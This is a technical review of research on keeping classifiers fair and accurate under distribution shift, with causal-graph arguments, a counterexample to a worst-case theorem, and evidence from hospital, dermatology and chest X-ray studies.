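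In Singh and colleagues' paper on covariate shift, the accuracy assumption allows the features to change freely as long as P(Y | S) stays the same, but the fairness assumption excludes most such changes. They acknowledge that it rules out changes in the direct causes of the outcome. In their credit-scoring example, A is sex and the target has a different share of women. For a lender that uses all the features, the guarantee holds only if women in the target have the same savings, ask for the same loans and repay as often as women in the source, and likewise for men.

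People can also cause an excluded change by responding to the predictor. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that prices policies by a car's colour and its number of safety features. A driver who installs safety features lowers both the predicted and the true risk of a claim, so a rule based on these features can stay accurate. But if one group can afford them more easily, its prices fall further than the other group's. The rule may then violate demographic parity, even if it satisfied it before drivers responded.

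The weights for a target without outcomes therefore always depend only on the group, as in the flu example. The only target data they require are the groups' shares, which a census might supply. Training a classifier to distinguish source records from target records would only add estimation error.

Leaving A out of the chosen features does not change this for demographic parity. The target error then depends on P(Y | S) and P(S). The accuracy assumption fixes P(Y | S). The fairness assumption fixes each group's distribution P(S | A), and P(S) is the average of these distributions weighted by the groups' shares.

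The accuracy assumption and the equalized odds version together imply C ⊥ R | A, which involves only features. If unlabelled target records show that the features have changed within a group, at least one of the two assumptions must be false. Finding no change would not prove that either is true. The assumptions are therefore easier to refute than Singh and colleagues suggest when they write that only the demographic parity version can be tested without outcomes from the target.

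### Limits on changes in the group mix

Singh and colleagues state that their method can handle any shift that changes the distribution of the sensitive attribute A, but this may not hold if A and the outcome Y share an unobserved cause. Suppose A is whether a patient has health insurance, Y is the patient's health, and unrecorded poverty affects both. At a site with generous public insurance, more patients are insured, but the insured patients are poorer on average than insured patients elsewhere, and so more often ill. In the graph, A is a collider between the site C and poverty, and conditioning on A opens the path C → A ← poverty → Y. The problem is less likely for an attribute such as age, which poverty does not cause, although selection into the data could still create a link.

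The paper's graphical description of the covered changes also contains a slip. It includes changes that reach Y only by a non-causal path C → … → M ← … Y, "for some feature M ∈ S". But M is a collider on this path, so S must exclude M and anything downstream of it. Singh and colleagues do this in their own examples, such as when they leave temperature out of the flu predictor. For their sepsis example, they explain that leaving out a feature blocks the effect of a change in treatment policy.

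### The worst-case theorem

The theorem that Singh and colleagues use to justify training without target records compares rules by their error in the worst possible target.

Let 𝒫 be the set of distributions that satisfy both assumptions for S and agree with the source wherever the assumptions require it. Let f* be the rule with the lowest source error among fair rules that use only S. The theorem states that f* minimises

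max over P in 𝒫 of P(f(X, A) ≠ Y)

among all rules that are fair throughout 𝒫, including rules that use other features. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the error may approach its worst value without reaching it.)

The theorem applies to demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, but not to equalized odds, the definition used in the flu example. It assumes that all distributions have densities with respect to a common measure, and that the probability of Y = 1 given the features has a positive density over the whole range from 0 to 1.

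The proof has four steps.

1. Call the source distribution Q and the left-out features Z. Construct a distribution P in which S and Y are distributed as in the source, while Z is noise: p(s, z, y) = q(s, y) · q(z). P satisfies both assumptions, so it belongs to 𝒫.
2. Take any fair rule f. Its error under P is at least as large as the error of the best fair rule under P.
3. By a 2017 theorem of Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the best fair rule has a cut-off for each group and predicts Y = 1 for people whose probability of Y = 1 exceeds it. Under P, that probability depends only on S because Z is noise. The best fair rule therefore uses only S.
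4. S and Y have the same distribution under P as in the source. The best fair rule under P is therefore f*, with the same error as in the source.

So for every fair rule, there is some target where its error is at least as high as the error of f* in the source. But the theorem compares worst-case errors, and the worst-case error of f* may be higher than its source error. These two errors are equal if the group shares are fixed and A is among the chosen features, because S and Y then have the same joint distribution throughout 𝒫. If the shares can vary, the error of f* can vary with them, and the proof no longer establishes the theorem.

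Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, whose proof Singh and colleagues adapted, avoid this problem. For every distribution Q in their family, not only the source, they construct a distribution P under which any competing predictor does at least as badly as theirs does under Q. This works because the mean of Y given S is the best prediction for each value of S, however common that value is. Kühne and colleagues extend the result to probabilistic predictions of a binary outcome.

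A fairness constraint removes this advantage because it links the groups' cut-offs, and the best compromise depends on how large the groups are. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the most accurate rules under several such constraints. For demographic parity, an earlier report by Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, gives the cut-offs explicitly:

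½ + λ/(2p₁) for group 1 and ½ − λ/(2p₀) for group 0.

Here p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares, and λ is the number that makes the rates of positive predictions equal. The smaller group's cut-off moves further from ½, because errors in that group add less to the total.

The counterfactual fairness version of the theorem avoids this problem because no constraint links the groups. Predicting the more likely outcome for each value of S is therefore best for every distribution of S.

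### A counterexample

The theorem itself fails when group shares vary, as the following calculation shows. It does not come from any of these papers. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, and let

P(Y = 1 | x, A = 1) = x^(1/9) and P(Y = 1 | x, A = 0) = x^9.

About 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 then have Y = 1. Group 1 makes up 90% of the source, and only the group shares change between settings. Both assumptions hold for S = {X, A}, as do the theorem's density conditions. We require exact demographic parity.

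In both groups, people with a higher x are more likely to have Y = 1. Whatever share of a group a rule selects, it makes the fewest errors by selecting those with the highest x. Since X has the same distribution in both groups, demographic parity then requires the same cut-off t on X for both. The error rates are

- 0.1 − t + 1.8·t^(10/9) in group 1
- 0.9 − t + 0.2·t^10 in group 0.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the source error is lowest at the cut-off t where 1.8·t^(1/9) + 0.2·t^9 = 1, so t ≈ 0.005. The two groups' error rates are equal at a cut-off of about 0.48.

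| Cut-off on X | Error in group 1 | Error in group 0 | Error in the source | Error if 90% are in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.895 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The rule trained on the source selects 99.5% of people. This works well for group 1, and group 0 is too small in the source for its errors to add much to the overall error. As group 0's share of the target approaches 100%, the rule's error approaches 0.895. The other rule is equally fair, and its error never exceeds about 0.42. The source-trained rule is therefore not worst-case optimal, contrary to the theorem.

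The formula from Zeng and colleagues confirms the first cut-off. With λ = 0.1, it gives cut-offs on the probability of Y = 1 of 0.5 + 0.1/1.8 ≈ 0.556 for group 1 and 0.5 − 0.1/0.2 = 0 for group 0. At x = 0.005, that probability is about 0.556 in group 1 and practically zero in group 0.

When A is among the chosen features, each group's error rate is the same throughout 𝒫, so the service can estimate both rates from source records. If the group shares could take any value, the service could guard against the worst case by choosing the fair rule whose larger group error rate is smallest. If it knew that the shares lay within some range, it would need to check each rule's overall error only at the two ends of that range, because the overall error changes linearly with the shares.

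Knowing the target shares, or bounds on them, can also help to certify fairness, as in a method by Giguere and colleagues that Barrainkua and colleagues describe. The method trains a fair model on one part of the source data and uses the rest to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on unfairness in the target. If the bound is too high, the method returns no model. Taturyan and colleagues instead train for fairness under any group mix, without knowing the mix in advance. Neither guarantee would resolve the counterexample, because both rules there stay perfectly fair and only accuracy suffers.

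### Targets that the graph rules out

Even without a fairness constraint, the worst case in these theorems can be too pessimistic, because the set 𝒫 contains every distribution that satisfies the assumptions for S, including some that the causal graph rules out.

Kühne and colleagues construct a model that we can describe as a laboratory test. In every setting, half of the patients are ill. The test is always right on samples that arrive on time and wrong on 10% of those that arrive late. Whether a sample arrives late depends on the setting, C, and on whether the patient is ill. The graph has the arrows C → delay ← illness and delay → test ← illness.

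The delay is a collider, and the test result is downstream of it, so using either feature opens a path from C to illness. Only the empty set separates C from illness. A predictor that uses no features gives everyone a 50% chance of illness, and any yes-or-no prediction based on it is wrong half the time. A predictor that always followed the test result would be wrong at most 10% of the time in every setting.

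The proofs construct a target in which every left-out feature is noise. In this graph, the setting affects only the delay, so no change of setting could turn the test into noise. Dropping the test therefore protects against a target that cannot occur.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* gives a counterexample: a model in which a predictor that uses all the stable information has a larger squared error than one that ignores the features.

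Kühne and colleagues also give conditions under which predicting from a well-chosen invariant set is worst-case optimal among all predictors. One version has two requirements. First, there must be a possible setting in which every direct effect of Y that the setting acts on becomes noise. Second, no other direct effect of Y can be downstream of these. The flu graph meets the second requirement because temperature is the only effect of flu. It meets the first only if there could be a site where recorded temperatures are unrelated to illness. If even the worst site takes temperatures reasonably well, a predictor that ignores them may lose accuracy for no benefit. Kühne and colleagues do not extend these conditions for accuracy to predictors with a fairness constraint.

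## Hospital data with one artificial change and two real ones

After the flu simulation, Singh and colleagues tested their method on real patient records but created the differences between source and target themselves. Schrouff and colleagues later examined two models transferred between patient populations with real differences.

### Kidney injury: an artificial change

Acute kidney injury is a rapid loss of kidney function that affects more than half of intensive-care patients. Hospitals want to predict it so that staff can monitor at-risk patients more closely. An earlier model predicted it well, but its developers used records of US military veterans, few of whom were women. If such a model missed more cases among women elsewhere, women would get less of the extra monitoring.

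Singh and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one American hospital. They excluded patients who died in hospital or arrived with kidney problems, which left 24,852 admissions. About a fifth of these involved a kidney injury. The features were age, sex, race, vital signs, other diseases and laboratory tests. One of the best predictors was blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a waste product that healthy kidneys remove.

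The researchers randomly assigned two thirds of the admissions to the source and one third to the target. They then removed half of the women from the source, which cut women's share there from 40% to 25%. They also deleted the BUN result for half of the target patients, as if the target hospital ordered the test less often. The graph represents these changes as arrows from C to sex and to BUN.

The chosen features were everything except BUN. They satisfy both the accuracy and the fairness assumption because the researchers deleted records at random. The remaining features and kidney injury have the same distribution in the source and the target, both among women and among men. The study therefore shows how well the method works on real records when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in real hospitals.

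The results below are medians over 50 runs. As in the flu simulation, the researchers measured unfairness against the overall rate for patients with the same outcome. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model finds ill patients without flagging many others, and suits fairly rare outcomes.

| Features | Equalized odds enforced | Unfairness in the target | Area under the precision-recall curve |
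|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| All except BUN | No | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| All | Yes | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| All except BUN | Yes | 0.019 | 0.645 |

Singh and colleagues report that their method reduced unfairness by 47% and the area under the curve by 0.8%. Both models in this comparison leave out BUN, so it measures the effect of the constraint alone. Leaving out BUN made the constrained model about 4% more accurate but did not change its fairness, probably because the researchers had deleted BUN results equally often for women and men. The unfairness was modest to begin with. Men make up about 60% of the target, so the figures reported correspond to a gap between the sexes of roughly 6 percentage points before the constraint and 3 after it.

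The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the accuracy gain. They replaced each missing BUN result with the average from the training data, so a patient with failing kidneys could appear to have an ordinary result. This crude substitution may be why the models that used BUN did worse. A model that handled missing values better might have benefited from BUN for the half of patients who still had a result.

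Singh and colleagues planned to repeat the work across several hospitals. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (2022), three of these researchers later took models trained at one hospital to predict death and tested them at others. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived. The median AUC over all pairs of hospitals was 0.80, but the AUC of models from the hospital with the most patients fell by a median of 0.087 at other hospitals. Most models also gave risks that were too extreme, and disparities between groups varied widely across pairs of hospitals.

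### Skin conditions and intensive care: two real changes

The dermatology model of Schrouff and colleagues identifies 26 common skin conditions, plus a category for all others, from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. The researchers trained it on 12,024 American cases and counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The table gives its accuracy on new American cases, on 1,843 cases from Colombia, and on cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

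| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The gap between the best and worst age groups was about 1 percentage point in the source, 13 in Colombia, and 21 in the cancer clinics. The gap between women and men stayed at about 1 point in Colombia, so a model can stay fair for one attribute while becoming unfair for another.

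The second model uses the first 24 hours of records to predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source data covered 17,641 patients in the general medical, surgical and trauma units in MIMIC-III, and the target data covered 10,442 patients in the same hospital's two heart units. Many American hospitals have only one intensive-care unit, so a risk score has to work for both general and heart patients.

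Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.7%, so checking that alone would have revealed no problem. But the gap between the sexes grew from about 1 percentage point to 2.7. The gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but different groups were affected. In the general units, the model was about 5 points less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for those under 30, while in the heart units it was slightly more accurate for the 45-to-64 group.

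### A test for which mechanisms changed

To explain these failures, Schrouff and colleagues developed a test for each possible arrow from C. A variable can differ between settings just because its causes differ. For example, Colombian patients may have different skin conditions just because they are older. The test removes such indirect effects as follows.

1. Draw a causal graph and list the direct causes of the variable in question. For the skin condition, these are age and sex.
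2. On part of the data, train a classifier to predict from these causes which setting a patient comes from.
3. Use the classifier to weight the other patients so that the causes have the same distribution in both settings. Patients whose age and sex are rare in their own setting count for more.
4. Compare the variable's weighted average in the two settings with a t-test.
5. Repeat this on many random resamples of the patients and combine the results into one p-value.

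A significant difference is evidence of an arrow from C to the variable. If a variable, such as age, has no causes in the graph, the researchers compare its distribution directly.

Suppose that 20% of younger patients and 10% of older patients have eczema in both settings. Half of the source patients are younger, but only 20% of the target patients are. Eczema then affects 15% of the source and 12% of the target. If we weight the patients so that each age group counts for half in both settings, the figure is 15% in both. The settings differ in age, but there is no sign of an arrow from C to eczema.

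Photographs contain too many values to compare one by one, so the researchers train a model on the source to predict the condition from the photographs, and compare its outputs in both settings. If the photographs have the same distribution in both settings, so do the outputs. But the photographs may differ in ways that the outputs don't reflect or that leave the average output unchanged, so a significant result is more informative than a non-significant one.

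The weighting also balances only recorded causes. If an unrecorded cause differs between the settings, the test may produce an arrow from C that actually reflects the effect of that cause. Testing for label shift also requires outcomes from the target.

Schrouff and colleagues checked the test on dermatology data where they knew the correct result. They first compared random samples of the American data, using a 5% significance threshold. Between 2% and 8.5% of the tests for individual conditions gave false positives, and the rate varied more when there were fewer patients to estimate the weights. Next, they removed younger patients with acne from one dataset, which raised the average age of acne patients by about ten years. The test correctly found changes in age and in how often patients had acne, and no change in the photographs.

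Schrouff and colleagues also shuffled the condition labels at random. The test detected a change in 19 of the 27 label categories but none in the photographs. It should have detected a change in the photographs too, because it examines their distribution given the label, and after the shuffle, photographs labelled "eczema" showed all kinds of conditions. The researchers count the result for the photographs as correct because they had not altered the photographs.

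### The arrows in each application

In the comparison with Colombia, Schrouff and colleagues found all three kinds of change:

- C → A. The median patient was 40 in the source and 44 in the target. The sexes had similar shares in both.
- C → Y. Three of the 27 label categories differed in frequency after adjusting for age and sex. Among older women, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the source, and actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage, was more common in the target.
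- C → X. The photographs differed even after adjusting for age, sex and condition. One visible difference was their number. Among older women with a common type of benign growth, the median was three photographs per case in the source and five in the target.

The cancer clinics differed more, with significant changes in 25 label categories. Biopsies had confirmed some of the diagnoses there, whereas the American labels came from clinicians' opinions. The test compares only how often each label occurs, so it does not measure whether the labels are equally reliable.

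The graph for intensive care includes age and sex, earlier diagnoses, treatments, laboratory results and vital signs, and length of stay. The heart patients were older, and 65% of them were men, compared with 50% in the general units. The researchers also found that C directly affected treatments and five of 30 earlier diagnoses. They did not detect a direct effect on laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or on length of stay (p = 0.18).

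These last two results are weak evidence that nothing changed. To test the length of stay, the researchers had to balance age, sex, earlier diagnoses and 5,873 treatment variables. A classifier could identify the type of unit from these with 87.2% accuracy, so the two groups of patients overlapped little, and weighting makes the comparison depend heavily on the few who were similar. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the test may have lacked the power to detect a change. They also think that the reason for admission, which the graph omits, is a main cause of every variable. It differs between heart units and general units, so a direct effect on the length of stay is plausible.

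### Why no feature set passes in intensive care

Even if C had no arrow to the length of stay, no set of features would satisfy both assumptions. The type of unit affects a patient's earlier diagnoses, which affect the length of stay. Treatments create a similar path. To block these paths, the predictor must use both diagnoses and treatments, but the fairness assumption rules out both because C affects them directly, as it affected temperature in the flu example.

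Using only age and sex, or no features at all, satisfies the fairness assumption but leaves both paths open, so the search returns no solution. Schrouff and colleagues describe the result as a trivial predictor that cannot use any observed variable.

They based this graph on the one from the kidney study. The search succeeded there because the artificial changes affected only the share of women and one blood test, which the model could do without. Moving to a heart unit changes which diseases patients have and how doctors treat them, and a useful model needs that information.

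In dermatology, the arrow from C to the skin condition alone rules out every feature set. Even without that arrow, choosing among the pixels of a photograph would make little sense, because individual pixels have no fixed meaning. Developers can instead mask parts of each picture, but this requires a mask for every training image and gives no guarantee.

### Enforcing equalized odds in the source

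A developer who finds no suitable feature set might still make the model fair in the source setting and hope that it stays fair in the new one. Schrouff and colleagues tried this for age groups in intensive care by adjusting a trained model's predictions. To measure violations of equalized odds, they compared the average predictions for different age groups among patients with the same outcome. They took the largest difference between groups for each of the two outcomes and averaged the two differences.

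In the source, the correction nearly eliminated the violation, reducing it to about 10⁻⁵, and cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 percentage points to 0.8. In the heart units, the violation rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap grew from 7 points to 11.4. A similar correction for demographic parity did not carry over either. It reduced the violation to about 10⁻⁵ in the source, but in the target the violation went from 0.066 to 0.078, a change within the range of uncertainty.

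The different age patterns probably explain part of the harm. The correction adjusts the predictions to remove the source's disparities, but the heart units had different disparities. An adjustment that helps the 45-to-64 group catch up in the general units may be unnecessary or harmful where the model already works well for them. When the mechanisms have changed, a near-zero violation in the source is therefore not evidence of fairness in the target.

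### Gaps that even the best model can have

An accuracy gap between groups in the target can remain even when the model has adapted successfully. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* examines evaluations that measure performance separately for each group. Its main result is that even the best possible model generally performs unequally if the groups differ in their features or outcomes, so more data would not remove such a gap.

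Suppose the best possible model identifies the right skin condition for 95% of patients with typical signs and 60% of patients with ambiguous signs, whatever their age. If 80% of younger patients and 40% of older patients have typical signs, the model's accuracy is 88% for the younger group and 74% for the older group. The 14-point gap arises only because ambiguous signs are more common among older patients.

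The paper recommends an adjusted comparison to detect this. We weight the whole population so that its features resemble those of one group, then compare the model's accuracy on the weighted population with its accuracy for that group. In the example, weighting the population so that 40% have typical signs gives an accuracy of 74%, the same as for older patients, so the signs explain the whole gap.

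The right variable to adjust for depends on how the groups differ:

- If they differ only in their features, and the same features imply the same risk, adjusting for the features explains the gap.
- If they differ only in how common the outcome is, adjusting for the outcome explains the gap, provided that the model does not use group membership.
- If the same disease looks different in each group, or the same features imply different risks, neither adjustment is enough in general. Adjusting for the risk score still works if the model gives the best possible prediction for each group.

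An adjusted comparison cannot show that a model is good. Suppose a poor model is right about 70% of typical cases and 50% of ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is 66% for younger patients and 58% for older patients. Adjusting for the signs again removes the whole gap, even though a better model would help both groups.

The researchers also applied their method to Californian census data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. When they predicted who had public health insurance, adding group membership improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the other features did not generally explain the performance gaps. When they predicted income, group membership helped less and the other features explained more of the gaps.

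The dermatology results need the same care because older Colombian patients may have conditions that are harder to recognise. Even a model trained in Colombia would then be less accurate for them. But the mix of conditions does not explain everything. For the benign growths mentioned above, Schrouff and colleagues found that accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, although they had few cases in each age group. Training a model on Colombian records and comparing its age gap with the American model's would help show how much of the gap comes from difficult cases and how much from a failure to adapt.

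### Other tests on hospital data

Larger studies confirm that fairness in the source setting does not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on datasets from other places. They varied the diagnosis, the sensitive attribute and the training method, including several methods designed to make models fairer.

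Models that were more accurate in the source were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in the source tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between fairness in the source and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for age in models detecting fluid around the lungs, and −0.50 for sex and race combined in models detecting a collapsed lung. The datasets differed in both images and disease frequencies, as in a compound shift. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' groups were often the fairest in new settings.

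Age gaps appear in other hospital studies too. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) describes a model built with the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals around Toronto to predict death within 14 days. Its performance varied with age but not with sex. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) tests an illness-severity score on 64,015 intensive-care patients. The score was worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived among older patients and among patients whose main language was not English. Even the best possible score could have such gaps, for example if older patients' risks are more alike.

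The evidence on skin colour is mixed and comes from small samples. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (*Predictive Representativity*, 2025) trained five neural networks on a widely used set of skin images and tested them on 167 images from Bogotá. All five were less reliable at identifying malignant growths on darker skin. The training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers could not check whether the gap already existed in the source. In the Colombian data of Schrouff and colleagues, the largest accuracy gap between skin types was 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6 in the source. However, only 131 of the Colombian patients had the darkest skin types.

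Adding records from other places doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian cases to the American training data, the model's overall accuracy in Colombia moved closer to its accuracy in the source, but the gap between age groups in Colombia was still 11.4 percentage points.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied the same remedy in 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients in the remaining ethnic groups.

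Tan and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which data would help a given group. Neither the number of patients from that group in the added data nor the group's share had a reliable effect. Choosing hospitals where the group's patients had similar features and outcomes did not help either, possibly because an overall similarity score does not distinguish differences in the patients from differences in how a hospital treats or records them. Chance may also have hidden some effects, since each test set had 400 patients and a group that made up a tenth of it would have had only 40. They had the best results when they combined added data with recalibration, which adjusts a model's predicted risks to match the observed rates.

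## Predicting a cause from its effects, where equal error rates bring stability

Feature selection is little help with X-rays or skin photographs. But a disease causes what appears in an image, so a model that diagnoses from images infers a cause from its effects, which researchers call anti-causal prediction. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) shows that in one version of this task, a model that satisfies equalized odds has the same expected loss, or risk, across a family of targets.

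### The graph and the targets it allows

Their example is the diagnosis of pneumonia (Y) from chest X-rays (X), with sex as the sensitive attribute A. The graph has these links:

- Y → X* → X. X* stands for the abnormal findings that pneumonia causes. Nobody records X*, but the image determines it exactly.
- A → X. Sex also affects the image.
- A ↔ Y. Sex and pneumonia are correlated in the data, although neither causes the other.

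Only the correlation between sex and pneumonia may change. The family of targets contains every distribution of the form

P(X | X*, A) · P(X* | Y) · P(Y) · P(A | Y, C = 1),

where the first three factors are the same as in the source and the last can be anything. A target can therefore have any mix of women and men among the ill, and any mix among the well. The overall frequency of pneumonia, its appearance and the effect of sex on the image must all stay fixed. The source must also include every combination of sex and disease that occurs in the target.

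Here, Singh and colleagues' fairness assumption for equalized odds holds for any features of the image, because P(X | Y, A) never changes. But their accuracy assumption fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 10% of well patients, whatever their sex. In the source, 30% of patients are ill, 90% of the ill are women and 90% of the well are men. A woman with the shadow has a 97% chance of pneumonia. If both 90% figures drop to 10% in the target, her chance is 28%.

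Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the size of this change for the same graph. If the image reveals the group,

log-odds of Y given X = log-odds of Y given X* + log [P(A = a | Y = 1) / P(A = a | Y = 0)].

Only the last term varies within the family. For women it is log 9 in the source and −log 9 in the reversed target. X* would be a separating set, since the chance of pneumonia given the shadow alone is 77% everywhere. But a search could not select X*, because it is not a column in the data.

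### Why equalized odds keeps the risk constant

For scores, Makar and D'Amour use a stronger form of equalized odds called separation, f(X) ⊥ A | Y. It requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group among people with the same outcome. They first show that a predictor that satisfies separation in the source has the same risk throughout the family. The proof has four steps.

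1. Divide the patients into four cells by outcome y and group (a or b). Let R(y, a) be the average loss in a cell. Images within a cell have the same distribution in every target, so R(y, a) never changes.
2. The risk in a target is the sum over y of P(Y = y) × [P(a | y) · R(y, a) + P(b | y) · R(y, b)], where P(a | y) and P(b | y) are the groups' shares of the people with outcome y.
3. Separation makes the scores, and therefore the losses, equally distributed in both groups given the outcome. So R(y, a) = R(y, b).
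4. The two shares add up to 1, so the bracket equals this common value whatever the shares are. P(Y) is fixed, so the sum is constant.

Suppose a model detects 90% of ill people in group a and 60% in group b. If group a makes up 80% of the ill, the model detects 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of ill people overall. If group a's share falls to 20%, the overall detection rate falls to 66%, although the rate within each group hasn't changed. A model that detects 80% in both groups detects 80% overall in either case.

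For yes-or-no predictions, the formula in step 2 also gives the converse. The error rate is the same for every possible mix only if R(y, a) = R(y, b) for both outcomes, which is equalized odds. The converse can fail for scores, because different score distributions can have the same average loss.

### The best predictor with constant risk

Constant risk alone is a weak property, since even a model that gives everyone the same score has it. Makar and D'Amour's second result is that the best predictor with constant risk is P(Y = 1 | X*), and that this predictor satisfies separation.

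1. The image determines X*, so P(Y = 1 | X*) is a function of the image and a model could learn it.
2. The family includes an idealised target in which sex and pneumonia are unrelated. There, the rest of the image adds nothing about pneumonia once X* is known, so no predictor beats P(Y = 1 | X*).
3. X* and Y have the same joint distribution throughout the family, so this predictor has constant risk.
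4. A better predictor with constant risk would also have to be better in the idealised target, which step 2 rules out.
5. Y d-separates X* from A. On the path A ↔ Y → X*, conditioning on Y blocks the link, and on A → X ← X* the collider X blocks it. So any function of X* satisfies separation.

The proof also shows why fairness appears to reduce accuracy. In the shadow example, the most accurate rule in the source flags only women with the shadow, so it misses every ill man. The table compares its error rate with that of a rule that ignores sex.

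| Women's share of the ill, and men's share of the well | Flag women with the shadow | Flag anyone with the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (source) | 9.1% | 13% |
| 50% | 21.5% | 13% |
| 10% | 33.9% | 13% |

In tests on the source setting alone, equalized odds raises the error by about four percentage points. Someone unsure what the target will be like might accept that increase to protect accuracy there, even if fairness didn't matter to them.

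Demographic parity has no such justification here. The rule that ignores sex flags 66% of women and 13% of men in the source, because more of the women are ill. To equalise these rates, a model would have to treat the same shadow as weaker evidence in a woman than in a man. Makar and D'Amour prove that if the best predictor with constant risk gives ill and well people different average scores, it satisfies demographic parity only in targets where sex and pneumonia are unrelated.

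### The chest X-ray experiments

Makar and D'Amour tested these results on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept 21,232 studies that showed either definite pneumonia or no abnormality, and set aside 30% for testing. They sampled the training data to match the proportions in the shadow example, so 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of these were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They made six test sets with the same frequency of pneumonia, but set both 90% figures to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

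They trained four versions of one neural network. Three had a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical.

- The plain network had no fairness penalty.
- The direct version penalised differences between women's and men's internal representations among patients with the same outcome, which targets equalized odds.
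- The weighted version first weighted patients so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, then penalised any difference between women and men.
- The parity version used the same penalty without weights, which targets demographic parity.

The plain network did best on data like its training data, but got worse quickly as the association weakened or reversed. The parity version learned to use sex in the opposite direction. Models whose loss varied less across the six test sets also had smaller violations of equalized odds, but not of demographic parity. The weighted version was more robust than the direct one and had smaller violations of equalized odds, even though only the direct one explicitly penalised those violations.

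Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples. They trained on batches of 64 images, and an average batch has about 19 patients with pneumonia, only two of them men. The direct penalty compares these two men with 17 women. Weighting has a similar weakness, since each man with pneumonia counts 6.6 times in the loss. They advise computing the direct penalty on both training and validation data, and trying the weighted version if the two values differ greatly.

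They present these results only as plots, but *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) reports numbers from an earlier experiment on the same X-rays. The table shows the average AUC over five runs.

| Training method | Same association as in training | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
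| Direct equalized odds penalty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Plain network | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The two experiments differ on whether the weighted method reduces accuracy. In the earlier experiment, it was more accurate than the plain network even without a shift. Its AUC still fell by 0.10 when the association disappeared, so it probably still used sex to some extent. Performance was closest to constant with the direct penalty, but it was also lower.

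In both experiments, the researchers created the association by sampling. This keeps P(X | Y, A) fixed, which is all the first result needs. The second result requires pneumonia to look the same in women and men, which sampling does not ensure.

### Which graph leads to which fairness criterion

Makar and D'Amour build on Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who study predictors that would give the same output if some irrelevant attribute of the input had been different. If the attribute is a sensitive one, this is counterfactual fairness. Such a predictor can use only the part of the input that A does not affect. Veitch and colleagues show that it then satisfies a criterion that depends on the graph:

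| Direction of prediction | Source of the link between A and Y | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes the features | Common cause or selection | Equalized odds |
| The features cause Y | Common cause | Demographic parity |
| The features cause Y | Selection | Equalized odds, under an extra condition |

D-separation explains the table. In the anti-causal graph, the path from A to the unaffected features runs through Y as a non-collider, so conditioning on Y blocks it. If the features cause Y and a common cause links Y to A, then Y is a collider (features → Y ← common cause → A), so the unaffected features are independent of A as long as we do not condition on Y.

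Selection means that whether a record enters the data depends on both A and Y. For example, a dataset might contain only films with many reviews. Selection opens the path features → Y → selected ← A, and conditioning on Y closes it. But conditioning on Y could also open a path through other features that A affects and that affect Y. The extra condition therefore requires that those features add no information about Y once A and the unaffected features are known. Later work extends this matching of graphs and criteria to three kinds of biased data.

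The converse does not hold, since a predictor can satisfy the right criterion on average and still treat some individuals differently because of A. Makar and D'Amour avoid counterfactuals altogether, partly because scholars dispute what it means to imagine a person with a different sex or race.

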